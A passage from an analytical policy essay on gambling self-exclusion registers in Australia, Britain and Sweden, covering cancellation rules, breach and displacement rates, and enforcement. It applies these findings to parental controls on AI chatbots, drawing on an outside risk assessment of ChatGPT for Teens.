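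Even random mistakes inflate take-up when few people want a restriction. Suppose 5 per cent of people want one and one choice in ten is a mistake. Then 4.5 per cent want it and accept, and another 9.5 per cent accept by mistake, so total take-up is 14 per cent. Carrera and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of commitment contracts and found that only 17 mentioned explanations of this kind.

Two other results support their argument. Members who had received the information about overestimating their visits were less likely to accept a contract for more exercise, although greater self-awareness should make a useful commitment more attractive. The researchers also estimate that those who accepted lost between $8 and $19 on average, largely because many missed their target and forfeited the $80.

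These objections apply less to phone limits. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, and that confusion on a single day cannot explain this. People who used the limits also tended to score higher on other measures of wanting to cut down.

Gambling registers fall somewhere in between. No experimenter offers them, and people have to find the website and prove their identity to join, so few are likely to join just to be agreeable. But relatives and lenders can still press someone into joining, and some people join by mistake. In a second Swedish survey, roughly 30 people wrote in their own reason for excluding themselves, and the most common was that they had done it by accident.

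### How hard it is to leave early

BetStop makes cancelling a ban slow and inconvenient. People joining for the first time cannot leave during the first three months. After that, someone with a longer ban can apply to cancel, but must first discuss it with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor and sign a legal declaration that they have done so. BetStop notifies any support person the applicant has named, then waits seven days before removing the applicant from the register. About 2 per cent of users have cancelled early, according to Eccles.

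In ACMA's survey, 14 per cent of respondents had tried to leave early and 2 per cent had succeeded. The few interviewees who had tried gave up because the process was complicated, and all of them were glad to still be on the register. Others said they would probably try to leave if it were easy. These accounts suggest that the obstacles stop some people who try to leave, though the low cancellation rate alone doesn't prove that the obstacles work, since most people never tried.

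The evidence conflicts on who cancels their ban. The company that runs BetStop told Eccles that people with longer bans are more likely to cancel. In ACMA's survey, 16 per cent of people with bans under a year said they had cancelled, compared with 2 per cent of those with longer fixed-term bans and none with lifetime bans. The company's account is more plausible, because it has records of every cancellation and a longer ban gives people more time to change their minds. First-time users with a three-month ban cannot cancel, so some respondents may have counted the end of their ban as a cancellation.

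People who have been on BetStop before are exempt from the three-month minimum and can apply to leave at any time, though the seven-day wait still applies. ACMA told Eccles that people who repeatedly join and leave are suffering significant harm. Eccles recommended applying the minimum to everyone and considering whether to require stronger proof that the consultation took place. Counsellors and campaigners had complained that leaving became too easy in 2024, when people were first able to make the declaration online.

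Stricter rules could also discourage people from joining. Some betting companies wanted BetStop to offer only permanent bans, but Eccles rejected the proposal, partly for this reason.

Sweden allows no early exit, but its longest fixed term is 12 months. After that, the ban continues until the person ends it, which they can do the same day. Shorter bans expire automatically. One Swede reported losing 1.4 million kronor on the day his ban ended. If someone can bet as soon as a ban ends, the pleasure is immediate again, and the ban no longer protects them. Several people interviewed by Tjernberg and colleagues also wanted a delay at this point, and one proposed one to three months' notice. Britain's regulator recommends a similar but much shorter delay, of one day, after a ban with a single operator.

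### Applying this to AI controls

In the model, the notice a parent gets when a teenager unlinks a ChatGPT account is a delayed penalty. If a late-night conversation is worth 1.6 to the teenager now, and a row with a parent the next day counts for only 0.6 of its full weight, that full weight must be at least 2.7 to deter the teenager. The notice will therefore restrain teenagers who dread the row but not those who expect little reaction. If the parent's settings stayed in force for a day after the teenager asked to unlink, they would work even if the parent never reacted. Meta's 24-hour period for reversing a decision to end supervision would have this effect only if the restrictions continued in the meantime.

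A delay can also harm a teenager who has a good reason to unlink quickly, for example if an abusive parent receives safety alerts about them. A company could reduce this risk by stopping the alerts immediately and delaying only the end of time limits.

When a parent starts the process, the teenager does not have to foresee a problem. This is an advantage over self-exclusion, which never reaches people who expect to control themselves. But the link still needs the teenager's consent, and a teenager who accepts only to please a parent may leave once the pressure ends, like the gambler who joined a register to get a mortgage. The review of BetStop, Australia's gambling self-exclusion register, judged it too early to let relatives or friends register someone else, according to AAP's *Lotteries under scrutiny for problem gambling register*.

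Parents can have present bias too. Setting up quiet hours takes effort now and the benefit comes later, so a parent may keep putting it off. A parent who can lift the restriction at once may do so to end an argument. A delay before changes take effect would help parents keep to their own rules.

When adults using BetStop have named a support person, the seven-day wait gives that person time to talk to them before the ban ends. Someone named as a Trusted Contact with OpenAI learns of their removal only after the arrangement has ended. BetStop users who cancelled early were less likely to have named a support person, though people who name one may be more determined to begin with.

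A complete ban would suit few chatbot users. Carrera and colleagues show that commitment becomes less attractive when people may later have a good reason to do what they ruled out. A gambler rarely needs to place a bet, but someone who locks themselves out of a chatbot may need it for work the next morning. Among the restrictions tested, Allcott and colleagues' phone limits are a better model for adults than a ban, because people chose their own daily allowance and could change it, with changes taking effect the next day.

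## How often the block fails where it should hold

Even a ban that is hard to cancel protects nobody if the supplier does not enforce it. A breach occurs when someone who has self-excluded uses a supplier that was supposed to refuse them. The woman from Leeds would breach her exclusion by betting in a shop on her list, or on a licensed website after joining Gamstop. Gambling at a casino outside her exclusion, or on an unlicensed website, would not be a breach.

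### Four quantities that share one name

Published breach figures can count any of four things:

- attempts, the share of excluded people who tried to gamble at a banned venue, whether or not they succeeded
- detected entries, the cases that staff noticed and recorded
- self-reported use, the share who say they gambled at a banned venue
- any gambling at all, including in places the ban never covered

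Suppose 100 people ban themselves from every betting shop in a town, and 30 of them try to bet in one during the next year. Staff turn 10 away on their first visit, and those 10 give up. The other 20 get in and bet, and staff later recognise 5 of them. Over the same year, 60 of the 100 gamble somewhere, mostly online. The breach rate, as defined, is 20 per cent, because 20 people got in and bet. Self-reports would also give 20 per cent if everyone were honest. Counting attempts would give 30 per cent, counting the people staff caught 15 per cent, and counting anyone who gambled at all 60 per cent.

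Detected entries are the hardest to interpret, because the number rises when staff recognise more of the excluded people who come in. If staff in the example had recognised everyone, the figure would have doubled to 30 per cent without anyone gambling more. Britain's regulator used to count detected entries, and recorded 10,468 "known breaches" in 2009–10, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Why self-exclusion is not an answer to problem gambling* (2012). It counted about 11,500 self-exclusions the year before and 20,823 the year after, but dividing breaches by exclusions does not give a rate, because gamblers often filled in several forms. Someone who joined at five shops and was caught ten times could add five exclusions and ten breaches.

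### Why the published rates run from 8 to 59 per cent

*A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (Kotter, Kräplin and colleagues, 2018) covers 19 studies of people who had excluded themselves from casinos and other physical venues. Across the studies, between 8 and 59 per cent breached the exclusion, and between 13 and 81 per cent stopped gambling altogether.

In the imaginary town, the figures ranged from 15 to 60 per cent although people's behaviour stayed the same, so differences in how breaches are measured could explain much of the spread in the real studies. They probably don't explain all of it, because the studies also covered different lengths of time. One of the 19 followed up people in Missouri four to ten years after they had enrolled. If 2 per cent of the people still keeping to their exclusion breach it each month, 11 per cent will have done so after six months,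 38 per cent after two years and 62 per cent after four. Real rates probably level off, because the people most tempted to return will tend to do so early. Even so, a less effective scheme can show a lower breach rate than a more effective one if it is studied for less time.

The schemes differ too. Some venues check everyone's identity at the door, while others rely on staff to remember photographs. Kotter and colleagues name better access controls as one way to reduce breaches. An average of the 19 rates would therefore not describe any particular scheme. A reader who uses one of the rates has to know what the researchers counted and for how long.

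### A scheme that a third of its members breached

Pickering and colleagues studied a scheme that let people exclude themselves from many venues in one application. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* summarises their study, which looked back at the experiences of people enrolled for up to 24 months. About a third had gambled in a venue they had named in their exclusion. This measure is the closest to the definition, but the true share could be higher because people may forget visits or prefer not to admit them.

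Members found it most helpful that they could exclude themselves from several venues at once, and the paperless system made enrolling easier. They kept to the exclusion mainly because they feared embarrassment if staff recognised them.

Unlike most other penalties, embarrassment comes at the same moment as the temptation, so present bias does not shrink it. In the earlier example, an evening's betting was worth 1.6 to a man with a beta of 0.6. Suppose the staff of a betting shop might challenge him, which would embarrass him and stop him from betting. If he thinks there is an even chance of a challenge, the embarrassment must exceed 1.6 to keep him at home. If he thinks the chance is one in ten, it must exceed 14.4, because (0.9 × 1.6) ÷ 0.1 = 14.4.

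A self-excluded gambler is deterred by his perceived chance of being stopped, which may be much higher than the real one. A scheme with poor checks can therefore still restrain people who assume that the checks are good, but it loses this effect on anyone who has tried to gamble and was not stopped.

### Undercover tests in British shops and arcades

Several journalists have tested how often self-exclusion fails by excluding themselves and then trying to gamble. In the most recent test, all nine betting shops in the Canterbury area took bets from a self-excluded KentOnline reporter, according to *Kent Bookies Let Self-Excluded Reporter Bet, Probe Finds* (2026). After he reported the breaches, six of the shops took his bets again.

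KentOnline had found much the same in an earlier test. Its journalist Jack Dyson excluded himself from all the betting shops in Canterbury and two nearby towns, and the scheme circulated his photograph. Within weeks he had placed a bet in all 15 shops. The BBC carried out two tests in Grimsby. In the first, a reporter played in 16 shops before one challenged him (Racing Post, *Gambling Commission to look into self-exclusion after BBC investigation*, 2017). In the second, another journalist tried to gamble a year after excluding himself, and five of 21 shops refused him (SBC News, *UK gambling embarrassed by BBC report on GamStop MOSES self-exclusion failures*, 2019).

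Slot-machine arcades were no better at enforcing self-exclusion. CARE's *Gambling watchdog probes failures in self-exclusion scheme* (2025) describes a journalist who excluded himself from all arcades within 40 kilometres of Portsmouth. One turned him away, but 13 others let him play, including one 100 metres from the arcade that refused him. Staff at some of them helped him with the machines and offered him snacks.

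| Test | Venues tried | Venues that let the reporter gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Grimsby betting shops, 2017 | 21 | 19 |
| Grimsby betting shops, reported 2019 | 21 | 16 |
| Canterbury district betting shops, earlier test | 15 | 15 |
| Portsmouth area arcades, 2025 | 14 | 13 |
| Canterbury area betting shops, 2026 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 72 |

In these five tests, venues failed to stop the reporter nine times out of ten. That is probably worse than average, since a newspaper has less reason to publish a test in which every shop refuses the reporter. Reporters are also strangers to the staff, and after the first Grimsby test an industry spokesman argued that staff normally know the people who exclude themselves from their shop. That objection is fair for a shop where someone bets every day, but weaker for the other shops on the list, which that person may never have entered.

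The spokesman also cited an independent review of the betting-shop scheme, in which 71 per cent of participants said they had not tried to use a banned shop since signing up. This is consistent with the undercover results. If shops refuse one visit in ten, the chance of being refused by three shops in a row is one in 1,000. Almost everyone who tries will get in, so the breach rate will be close to the share who try, which in this review was at most 29 per cent. Most of the protection then comes from people staying away, and very little from staff stopping them.

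Studies outside Britain found similar results. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools* also covers work by McCormick and colleagues, who found that about a fifth of excluded people had tried to breach their exclusion. After six months, problem gambling symptoms had fallen less in this group than in the rest. Hayer and colleagues analysed records of people excluded from physical venues and found that poor checks had allowed some of them to gamble. Staff responded properly in only 7 per cent of cases where customers showed signs of problem gambling. Hayer and colleagues suggest that venues comply so poorly because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to protect.

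Britain's betting shops have relatively few excluded people to recognise. Their scheme had 9,075 active exclusions in the year to April 2026, according to the Gambling Commission, compared with more than 600,000 on Gamstop's online list.

### Betting accounts that stay open

A ban ought to fail less often online, because the company checks its customers' details against the register and nobody has to recognise a face. According to The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules*, companies in Australia must keep people on the BetStop register out of their old accounts, refuse them new ones and send them no marketing. The regulator, ACMA, has found companies breaking each of these rules.

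Evans (2026), in *BetStop failures put Palmerbet's self exclusion controls under scrutiny*, reports that a customer of the bookmaker Palmerbet joined the BetStop self-exclusion register on 2 September 2023. Palmerbet should have closed the customer's account as soon as practicable, but left it open until 22 February 2025 and took bets on 18 occasions in the last three months it was open. Palmerbet had supplied inaccurate personal information about the customer, which is one of several ways a register can fail to identify someone.

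Those bets began about 15 months after the customer had joined. An open account may do no harm for a long time, while the person still wants to stop, but they can use it if they change their mind. This is why ACMA treats an open account as a breach even if nobody uses it. In 2025 it fined Unibet A$1 million, its first financial penalty under the BetStop rules, although ACMA (2025) acknowledged that no customer had bet from the accounts or received marketing while excluded. The rule also protects people whose exclusion has ended, because they have to open a new account to bet again, and ACMA wants that to be a deliberate choice.

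The number of breaches in these cases is a poor measure of how many people a company failed. Each extra day that an account stays open counts as another contravention, according to The Straight, an Australian news site. A customer of Winners Bookmaking joined BetStop on 5 September 2024, and the account remained open for 20 days. ACMA judged that the company should have closed it by 12 September (*Winners Bookmaking breaches gambling self-exclusion rules*, 2026). The account closed 13 days late, and ACMA (2026) recorded 13 contraventions in its investigation report. ACMA did not find that the company had provided any betting to the customer.

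The same arithmetic applies to larger cases. ACMA's *Ladbrokes and Neds breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2026) reports more than 500 breaches by Entain, which owns both brands. The investigation report by ACMA (2026) lists 449 for accounts left open and 59 for providing betting services to people on the register, with another 23 for failing to promote BetStop. According to Mediaweek's *Ladbrokes and Neds caught out*, Entain's systems had not linked all of each customer's accounts, and one account stayed open for more than a year. If breaches are counted by the day, that account could make up most of the 449. The 59 matter more to the people concerned because Entain should have refused them service.

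Marketing to excluded people is a different kind of failure because they do nothing to cause it. ACMA's *ReadyBet breaches gambling self-exclusion rules* (2025) reports that the bookmaker ReadyBet sent 273 texts and app notifications to people on the BetStop register. A message that arrives when someone is wavering exposes them to the temptation they joined the register to avoid.

These cases don't give a breach rate for BetStop as a whole, because ACMA publishes what it finds at the companies it investigates, and nobody has tested a random sample of registrants against every licensed site. The cases do suggest that online bans fail differently from bans in shops. A shop assistant who misses someone one day may recognise them the next, but software that cannot connect a customer to the register will usually miss that customer every time until someone corrects the record. The average failure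 rate online could therefore be low even if the ban fails every time for a few people.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, has run something like an undercover test of ChatGPT. Its Youth AI Safety Institute sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts, some in the weeks before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens and the same ones again afterwards. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

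Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Three other results concern whether the safeguards work when they are supposed to be on.

The most serious failure concerns parental alerts. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

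OpenAI disputes this. According to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), the company said that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute's results fit either explanation, because the accounts that triggered alerts were older and also had longer histories of worrying conversations. Testers could separate the two by linking an account, waiting a few days, and only then starting a worrying conversation for the first time. If an alert arrived, the account's history could not be the cause.

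OpenAI's explanation still leaves a gap in the protection, because a parent who links accounts after something alarming happens that evening would get no alerts for the first few hours. A parent who receives no alert also cannot tell whether the teenager is fine or the alert failed, and may watch less closely as a result. A gambler who places a bet in a banned shop, by contrast, knows that the ban has failed.

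The second result is that teenagers could leave study hours, the periods in which new chats open in a tutoring mode, even when a parent had set them. OpenAI confirmed that this is intentional, saying it had consulted education experts and teenagers and had designed study hours to be flexible rather than a lock. By the definition used for gambling, leaving study hours is not a breach, because OpenAI never promised to keep teenagers in them. The complaint is about the design and what parents are likely to assume a parental setting does.

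The remaining result concerns teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as when they are active and what they discuss, so that it can move likely minors to the teen version. It never moved the institute's adult-registered accounts in many days of testing, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users have some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test accounts may also not have behaved enough like real teenagers for the system to identify them. But two weeks is a long time for a child who has already given their age. During that time they are like the Palmerbet customer, because a rule covers them but the company has not recognised them.

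The institute also found that ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the institute's testers thought it should have. OpenAI countered that, according to its own larger dataset, it showed hotline information to under-18s more often over the period. Both can be true, since OpenAI could show hotlines more often and still miss over a quarter of the cases that need one.

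Both sides have a stake in the results. OpenAI is defending a product, and Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children. The institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including the makers of some products it tests, and says it keeps full editorial independence. Still, outsiders chose the prompts for its tests and published the failures, which seldom happens with a company's own figures. The tests measured how ChatGPT responded to testers, so they do not measure how often safeguards fail for real families.

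### Who has to fix it

In most of the cases here, the excluded person did not have to get round the ban. The Palmerbet customer used an account that the company should have closed. The people who received ReadyBet's messages did nothing at all. A gambler who walks into a banned shop has lapsed, but self-exclusion is meant for such lapses, and the shop had agreed to refuse them. These are failures by the supplier, and the supplier can correct them.

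Regulators have several ways to make companies enforce self-exclusion. In January 2026 ACMA announced action against six companies for breaches in 2024. Tabcorp paid A$112,680 and made a court-enforceable agreement to train staff and commission an outside review of how it verifies customers, according to ACMA's *Six wagering providers breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2026). Three of the others had to commission independent audits, and one received only a warning. In Britain, the regulator fined the arcade operator Holland Park Leisure £150,000 for self-exclusion failings, as Dawson (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission fines AGC operator over self-exclusion failings*. If Hayer and colleagues are right about the conflict of interest, companies will not look hard for their own failures, so regulators also need to send in their own testers. Six Kent shops took the reporter's money again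 after he had reported them, which suggests that a complaint alone is not enough.

Evasion is different, because the person hides who they are. The Swedish relative who had been betting through the family's accounts, for example, would have looked like an ordinary customer even to a bookmaker that checked every name correctly. Fining the bookmaker in such a case would achieve little. Closer identity checks can help, and so can treatment or involving someone who would notice the betting. Some places penalise the gambler instead, but that risks discouraging people from enrolling, or from admitting a lapse to someone who could help.

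For ChatGPT, OpenAI alone is responsible for the alerts. It could tell parents when linking is complete and let them send a test alert. For study hours, it could offer a locked version or make clear to parents that the teenager can leave. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system gets a user's age wrong. A teenager who gives a false date of birth has evaded the safeguard, but OpenAI built its age prediction system because it expects some teenagers to do this, and only OpenAI can make that system faster or more accurate.

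## Moving to suppliers the exclusion does not cover

Excluded customers can still gamble with businesses that are not on a register, even if every business on it refuses them. This is displacement, a move to a supplier or product that the exclusion does not cover. Unlike a breach, it involves no failure by the suppliers that are bound. For example, the woman from Leeds could join Gamstop and then use a site that operates from abroad without a British licence, without any Gamstop member breaking its promise.

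The scope for displacement depends on coverage (the share of available suppliers that the exclusion binds) and on how easy the remaining suppliers are to find. An exclusion that binds 99 of 100 betting sites still leaves one open, which is all an excluded gambler needs. If that site is the first result in a web search, the exclusion delays her by only a minute, but if finding it takes weeks of asking around, the exclusion may work almost as well as full coverage.

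### Swedes who gambled while excluded

Sweden's register, Spelpaus, leaves out only a few kinds of legal gambling, mainly lottery tickets from shops, bingo halls and the small casino tables that some restaurants run. Licensed sites check the register whenever someone logs in, so most of the gambling that excluded Swedes still do has probably moved to suppliers the register does not cover.

In May 2020 Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed 997 members of an online panel who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Seven per cent had excluded themselves at some point since Spelpaus opened in 2019, and 38 per cent of those had gambled during the exclusion. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, reported a similar survey, from May 2022, of 1,505 people who had gambled at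 least once in the past year. Nine per cent had excluded themselves, and 49 per cent of those had gambled during the exclusion. Between the two surveys, Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, reviewed the records of people who sought treatment at a gambling clinic in southern Sweden.

| Group | Had self-excluded | Gambled while excluded | 95% margin |
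|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent online gamblers, 2020 | 65 of 997 | 25 of 65 (38%) | 27–50% |
| Past-year gamblers, 2022 | 135 of 1,505 | 65 of 133 who answered (49%) | 40–57% |
| Clinic patients, 2021 | 60 of 74 | 41 of 60 (68%) | 57–80% |

The 38 per cent figure represents 25 out of 65 people. The standard error of a share p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.385 × 0.615 / 65), or 6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side give a range of about 27 to 50 per cent. Four more yes answers would have raised the figure to 45 per cent.

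The apparent rise to 49 per cent is weak evidence that displacement grew. With samples this small, the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 25. The surveys also asked whether people had ever gambled while excluded, and people had more time to do so by 2022, when Spelpaus had existed for more than three years.

Both surveys counted gambling of any kind. In 2020, 13 of the 25 people mentioned online casinos, 9 mentioned lottery tickets from shops and 4 mentioned online sports betting. Smaller numbers mentioned other games, and some people mentioned more than one kind. Lottery tickets sold in shops are legal and not covered by Spelpaus. An online casino that accepts an excluded person is either unlicensed or has failed to recognise them, perhaps because they are using someone else's identity. In 2022, 40 people mentioned online casinos. Håkansson and Komzia report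 this as 82 per cent of those who had gambled while excluded, which implies a denominator of 49, but it is 62 per cent of all 65.

Tjernberg and colleagues later cited the 38 and 49 per cent as the shares who had gambled with unlicensed companies, but neither survey included that question. They also cite a Swedish Gambling Authority survey that did include it, and the result was 25 per cent. The figures from the two panel surveys are fairly close to this if only online casinos are counted, at 20 per cent (13 of 65) and 30 per cent (40 of 133). About a quarter is a reasonable estimate of the share among Swedes who have self-excluded and whom such surveys reach.

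According to the clinic's records, 28 of the 41 patients who gambled while excluded used unlicensed websites. Another 9 either used someone else's identity, which is evasion, or went to unlicensed venues, which is displacement, but the two are not counted separately. The records have no information on how the remaining 4 gambled. So at least 28 of the 60 self-excluded patients (47 per cent) had moved to unlicensed sites.

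That figure describes people with a severe disorder who still needed help after excluding themselves. They matter because they probably suffer a large share of the harm. But the figure does not apply to everyone on the register, because people who joined Spelpaus and stopped gambling had less reason to come to a clinic.

Håkansson worked on all of these studies except the authority's own survey. The state-owned gambling company Svenska Spel funds his professorship. Håkansson and Åkesson say the company had no role in the research, but as a licensed operator it would gain if politicians acted against its unlicensed competitors, as several of the papers urge.

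### Why Gamstop's figure is so much lower

The research company Ipsos surveyed over 4,600 Gamstop users for its 2024 evaluation of the register, and only 8 per cent reported gambling on unlicensed or illegal sites. The margin of error for a sample that large is less than one percentage point, so chance does not explain why the Swedish figures are three to six times as high.

Gamstop quoted the 8 per cent in a newsletter to betting companies, in response to a much higher figure from an organisation called Deal Me Out. Deal Me Out had surveyed 100 people who had used the black market and had experienced gambling addiction, and 67 per cent were using it to get round Gamstop. Both results can be right, because the first is a share of people on the register and the second is a share of black-market users with a history of addiction. Eight per cent of 600,000 registrants is 48,000 people. If illegal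 sites had 72,000 British customers with a history of addiction, those 48,000 would make up 67 per cent of them. Deal Me Out's figure therefore does not show how many people on the register use illegal sites.

Part of the gap between Britain and Sweden comes from how the question was worded. Ipsos asked about unlicensed sites, which leaves out lottery tickets and betting shops. But the Swedish authority also asked about unlicensed companies and got 25 per cent, so wording explains the drop from 38 or 49 per cent to 25, but not the rest of the gap. British users may also under-report, because some do not know which sites are illegal. One woman told the Gambling Commission that she had not thought about licences when she looked for somewhere to gamble.

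The choice of respondents probably matters more. The Swedish panel surveys included only people who had gambled in the past year. Suppose 100 people exclude themselves, 20 of them gamble anyway, and 48 of the other 80 give up gambling entirely. A survey of past-year gamblers leaves out those 48. Of the remaining 52, 20 gambled while excluded, which is 38 per cent, although the true share is 20 per cent. In practice the distortion is smaller, because many Swedes had chosen bans of one to six months and could gamble legally for the rest of the year.

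Gamstop's survey has the opposite weakness. It went to the scheme's own users, and those who regularly bet on illegal sites may be less inclined to answer questions about how well self-exclusion is working. It also included recent joiners, who had had little time to lapse.

The markets also differ. Until 2019, overseas companies without a Swedish licence did much of the online business in Sweden and bought much of the advertising. Many Swedes will have known these brands, or had accounts with them, before Spelpaus existed. If they gambled on overseas sites during an exclusion, they may have been continuing an old habit rather than moving there because of the exclusion. The Swedish surveys did not record which sites people had used before.

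The 8 per cent figure looks like a low estimate of displacement to illegal sites in Britain, and the 25 per cent figure looks like a high estimate for registrants in general.

### Sites that advertise their absence from the register

The Gambling Commission held two 90-minute focus groups to find out why self-excluded people use illegal sites. It recruited people because they had used such sites while on Gamstop, so the discussions offer reasons for doing so but don't measure how common it is.

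They used the sites mainly because the sites let them in. Some also liked being able to pay by credit card or PayPal, particularly if they had asked their bank to block gambling payments. Most had found the sites by typing some version of "gambling sites not on GAMSTOP" into a search engine.

Operators know that excluded gamblers look for sites the exclusion does not cover. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* reports that many sites market themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". Hardly anyone else would search for that phrase, so a person who types it is almost certainly excluded, wants to gamble now, and has nowhere legal to do so online. Operators can therefore use the register's name to find the people it was meant to protect.

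The Gambling Commission tells the story of Harriet (not her real name), a 50-year-old with a PGSI score of 16, twice the threshold for problem gambling. Her daughter had helped her join Gamstop, and her sister had taken charge of her bank accounts for a time. With two months of her exclusion left, Harriet searched for sites she could still use and clicked on the first results. The sites sometimes threw her out in the middle of a game, miscalculated her winnings or made it hard to withdraw money, and she began taking screenshots to prove what she had won. She then received emails from other sites that advertised themselves as not on Gamstop. She changed her phone number and email address several times, but the messages and calls continued.

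Licensed companies have to stop marketing to someone who excludes herself. Harriet lost that protection with one search, and stopping gambling would not have restored it. Others in the focus groups also described constant messages. One woman said being contacted felt as if someone had reached into her new life.

In the present-bias example, an evening's betting was worth 1.6 to the man at the moment of temptation, so a nuisance of 2 would stop him from betting. If finding an unlicensed site were that much trouble, Gamstop would still work for him despite its incomplete coverage. An emailed link might reduce the nuisance to 0.2, too little to stop him. Taking down the advertising can therefore reduce displacement even if the sites stay online. According to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*, the Ipsos evaluation recommended restrictions on promoting illegal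 gambling through social media. Gamstop works with the regulator to report illegal operators and have their promotional content removed.

Coroners have raised the same problem. In January 2026 a coroner wrote to three government departments and the Gambling Commission because she was concerned that Gamstop does not cover unlicensed overseas sites. Her report, *Oliver Long* (Bradford, 2026), is of a kind that coroners issue when they think action could prevent future deaths. The law firm Leigh Day says that Long's bank statements showed intensive gambling on such sites after he had excluded himself. It describes a similar course of events in *Gambling Disorder contributed to the death of Ellen Mulvey, inquest concludes*. The inquests show that displacement can involve very heavy gambling, not only occasional lapses, but they cannot show how common this is or how these two people would have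 fared without Gamstop.

### The National Lottery and other legal gaps

People who self-exclude can also move to legal gambling. In October 2026 a senior coroner told the Gambling Commission that people on Gamstop can still play National Lottery draws online, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Coroner Flags GamStop's Exemption for National Lottery Draws After a Gambling-Related Death*. The coroner asked the regulator to bring the draws into the scheme, according to *Coroner Urges National Lottery To Join GAMSTOP* (2026).

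The case for doing so rests partly on how many people with a gambling problem play the lottery. GambleAware's *The national lottery why is change needed to reduce gambling harm* cites an estimate that 600,000 people with a gambling problem take part in the draw, more than for any other gambling product. That is mostly because so many people play it. The share of players with a problem is a better guide to risk, and GambleAware reports higher shares for scratchcards (7.7 per cent) and instant-win games (8.2 per cent) than for the draw. Neither measure proves that the lottery causes the problem, since people who gamble heavily tend to play many games.

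Lottery draws take place on fixed days, while online slot machines offer a new bet every few seconds, so someone who switches from slots to draws has probably reduced the harm. But an excluded gambler who logs in to buy a draw ticket is back on a gambling website, using an account and a payment card. For someone who is trying not to gamble at all, that may be enough to start again. In Gamstop's evaluation, 55 per cent of users said they had joined to stop gambling online altogether, though they could give several reasons (Gamstop, 2024). The exemption fails these users in particular, while others might be content to keep buying a weekly ticket.

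Sweden has already put online lotteries under Spelpaus, so the online gap is a matter of policy, not technology. Shop tickets are harder to cover because the cashier does not know who is buying. In Focus Gaming News' *UK National Lottery should comply with industry responsible gambling measures, charity says*, Allwyn, which runs the lottery, defends its approach by pointing out that its tickets and website direct players to support services. It also says it gives £1.6 million a year to research, treatment and prevention, but neither measure stops an excluded person from buying a ticket.

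People who have joined only Gamstop, the online register, can also still bet in shops. Gamstop's new chair said on taking office that he wanted to link the register more closely with the separate scheme for shops, according to SBC News. A single form for both would close this gap for people who do not think of the second scheme or do not have the strength to sign up twice.

### When a partial move still leaves a benefit

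Someone who gambles elsewhere during an exclusion may still benefit from it. Suppose a man loses £1,000 a month on licensed sites, joins a register, and then loses £300 a month on an unlicensed site. He would be counted as a failure in a survey, even though his losses have fallen by 70 per cent.

Whether he is also harmed 70 per cent less depends on the new site:

share of harm that remains = share of the gambling that moves × harm per pound at the new supplier, relative to the old one

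Suppose a gambler excludes himself from licensed sites and then loses 30 per cent as much as before, all of it on an unlicensed site. If each pound he loses there does twice as much harm, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of the original harm remains, a reduction of 40 per cent. The exclusion would leave him worse off only if the unlicensed site were more than 3.3 times as harmful per pound. But if he moves all his gambling there, the exclusion leaves him worse off even if the unlicensed site is only slightly more harmful per pound.

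Unlicensed sites are probably more harmful. Håkansson and Widinghoff suggest that offshore sites may carry higher risks and protect their customers less. They may accept credit cards, so people can lose borrowed money. Harriet had trouble getting her winnings out, and a customer whose site refuses to pay is unlikely to get help from a regulator abroad. Most importantly, an unlicensed site has no duty to honour a second self-exclusion, so a gambler who wants to stop again has no equivalent tool.

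Gambling with a licensed company is not always safer, however. Gareth Evans gambled heavily online, mostly with the licensed bookmaker William Hill, before he joined Gamstop in 2020. A coroner found in 2026 that the company's failure to intervene had contributed to his death, according to Leigh Day's *Inquest into the death of 40-year-old Gareth Evans* (2026). The gap in protection between licensed and unlicensed sites may be narrower in practice than the rules suggest.

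Average harm can fall across a group even when some of its members end up worse off. Suppose 100 gamblers who suffer equally all join a register, and 75 stop while 25 move all their gambling to sites that are twice as harmful. Total harm halves, but it doubles for those 25. If the share who moved were 47 per cent, as at the clinic, about 94 per cent of the harm would remain. Both results assume that everyone else stops completely, which is too optimistic, and that those who move take all their gambling with them, which is too pessimistic.

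There is little evidence on how much money moves to other suppliers. The Swedish surveys asked whether people had gambled, so one lottery ticket counted the same as a month at an online casino. Håkansson and Åkesson call for research that uses gambling or loan records from before and after the exclusion. Tjernberg and colleagues point to a temporary deposit limit that Sweden imposed during the pandemic. Heavy gamblers often moved to other companies when they reached it, but many customers still said it had reduced their gambling. One woman the researchers interviewed thought Spelpaus itself gave "a little bit of a false sense of security". If her family also relaxes because she has joined, they may take longer to notice if she gambles again.

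### Switching between AI services

No register covers chatbots, so when a parent sets quiet hours on ChatGPT, the restriction applies to only one account at one company. The teenager can still open a competitor's app. Many services also allow some use without logging in, or let someone open a second account with another email address. People can also download some capable models for free and run them on a home computer, where no company can refuse them access.

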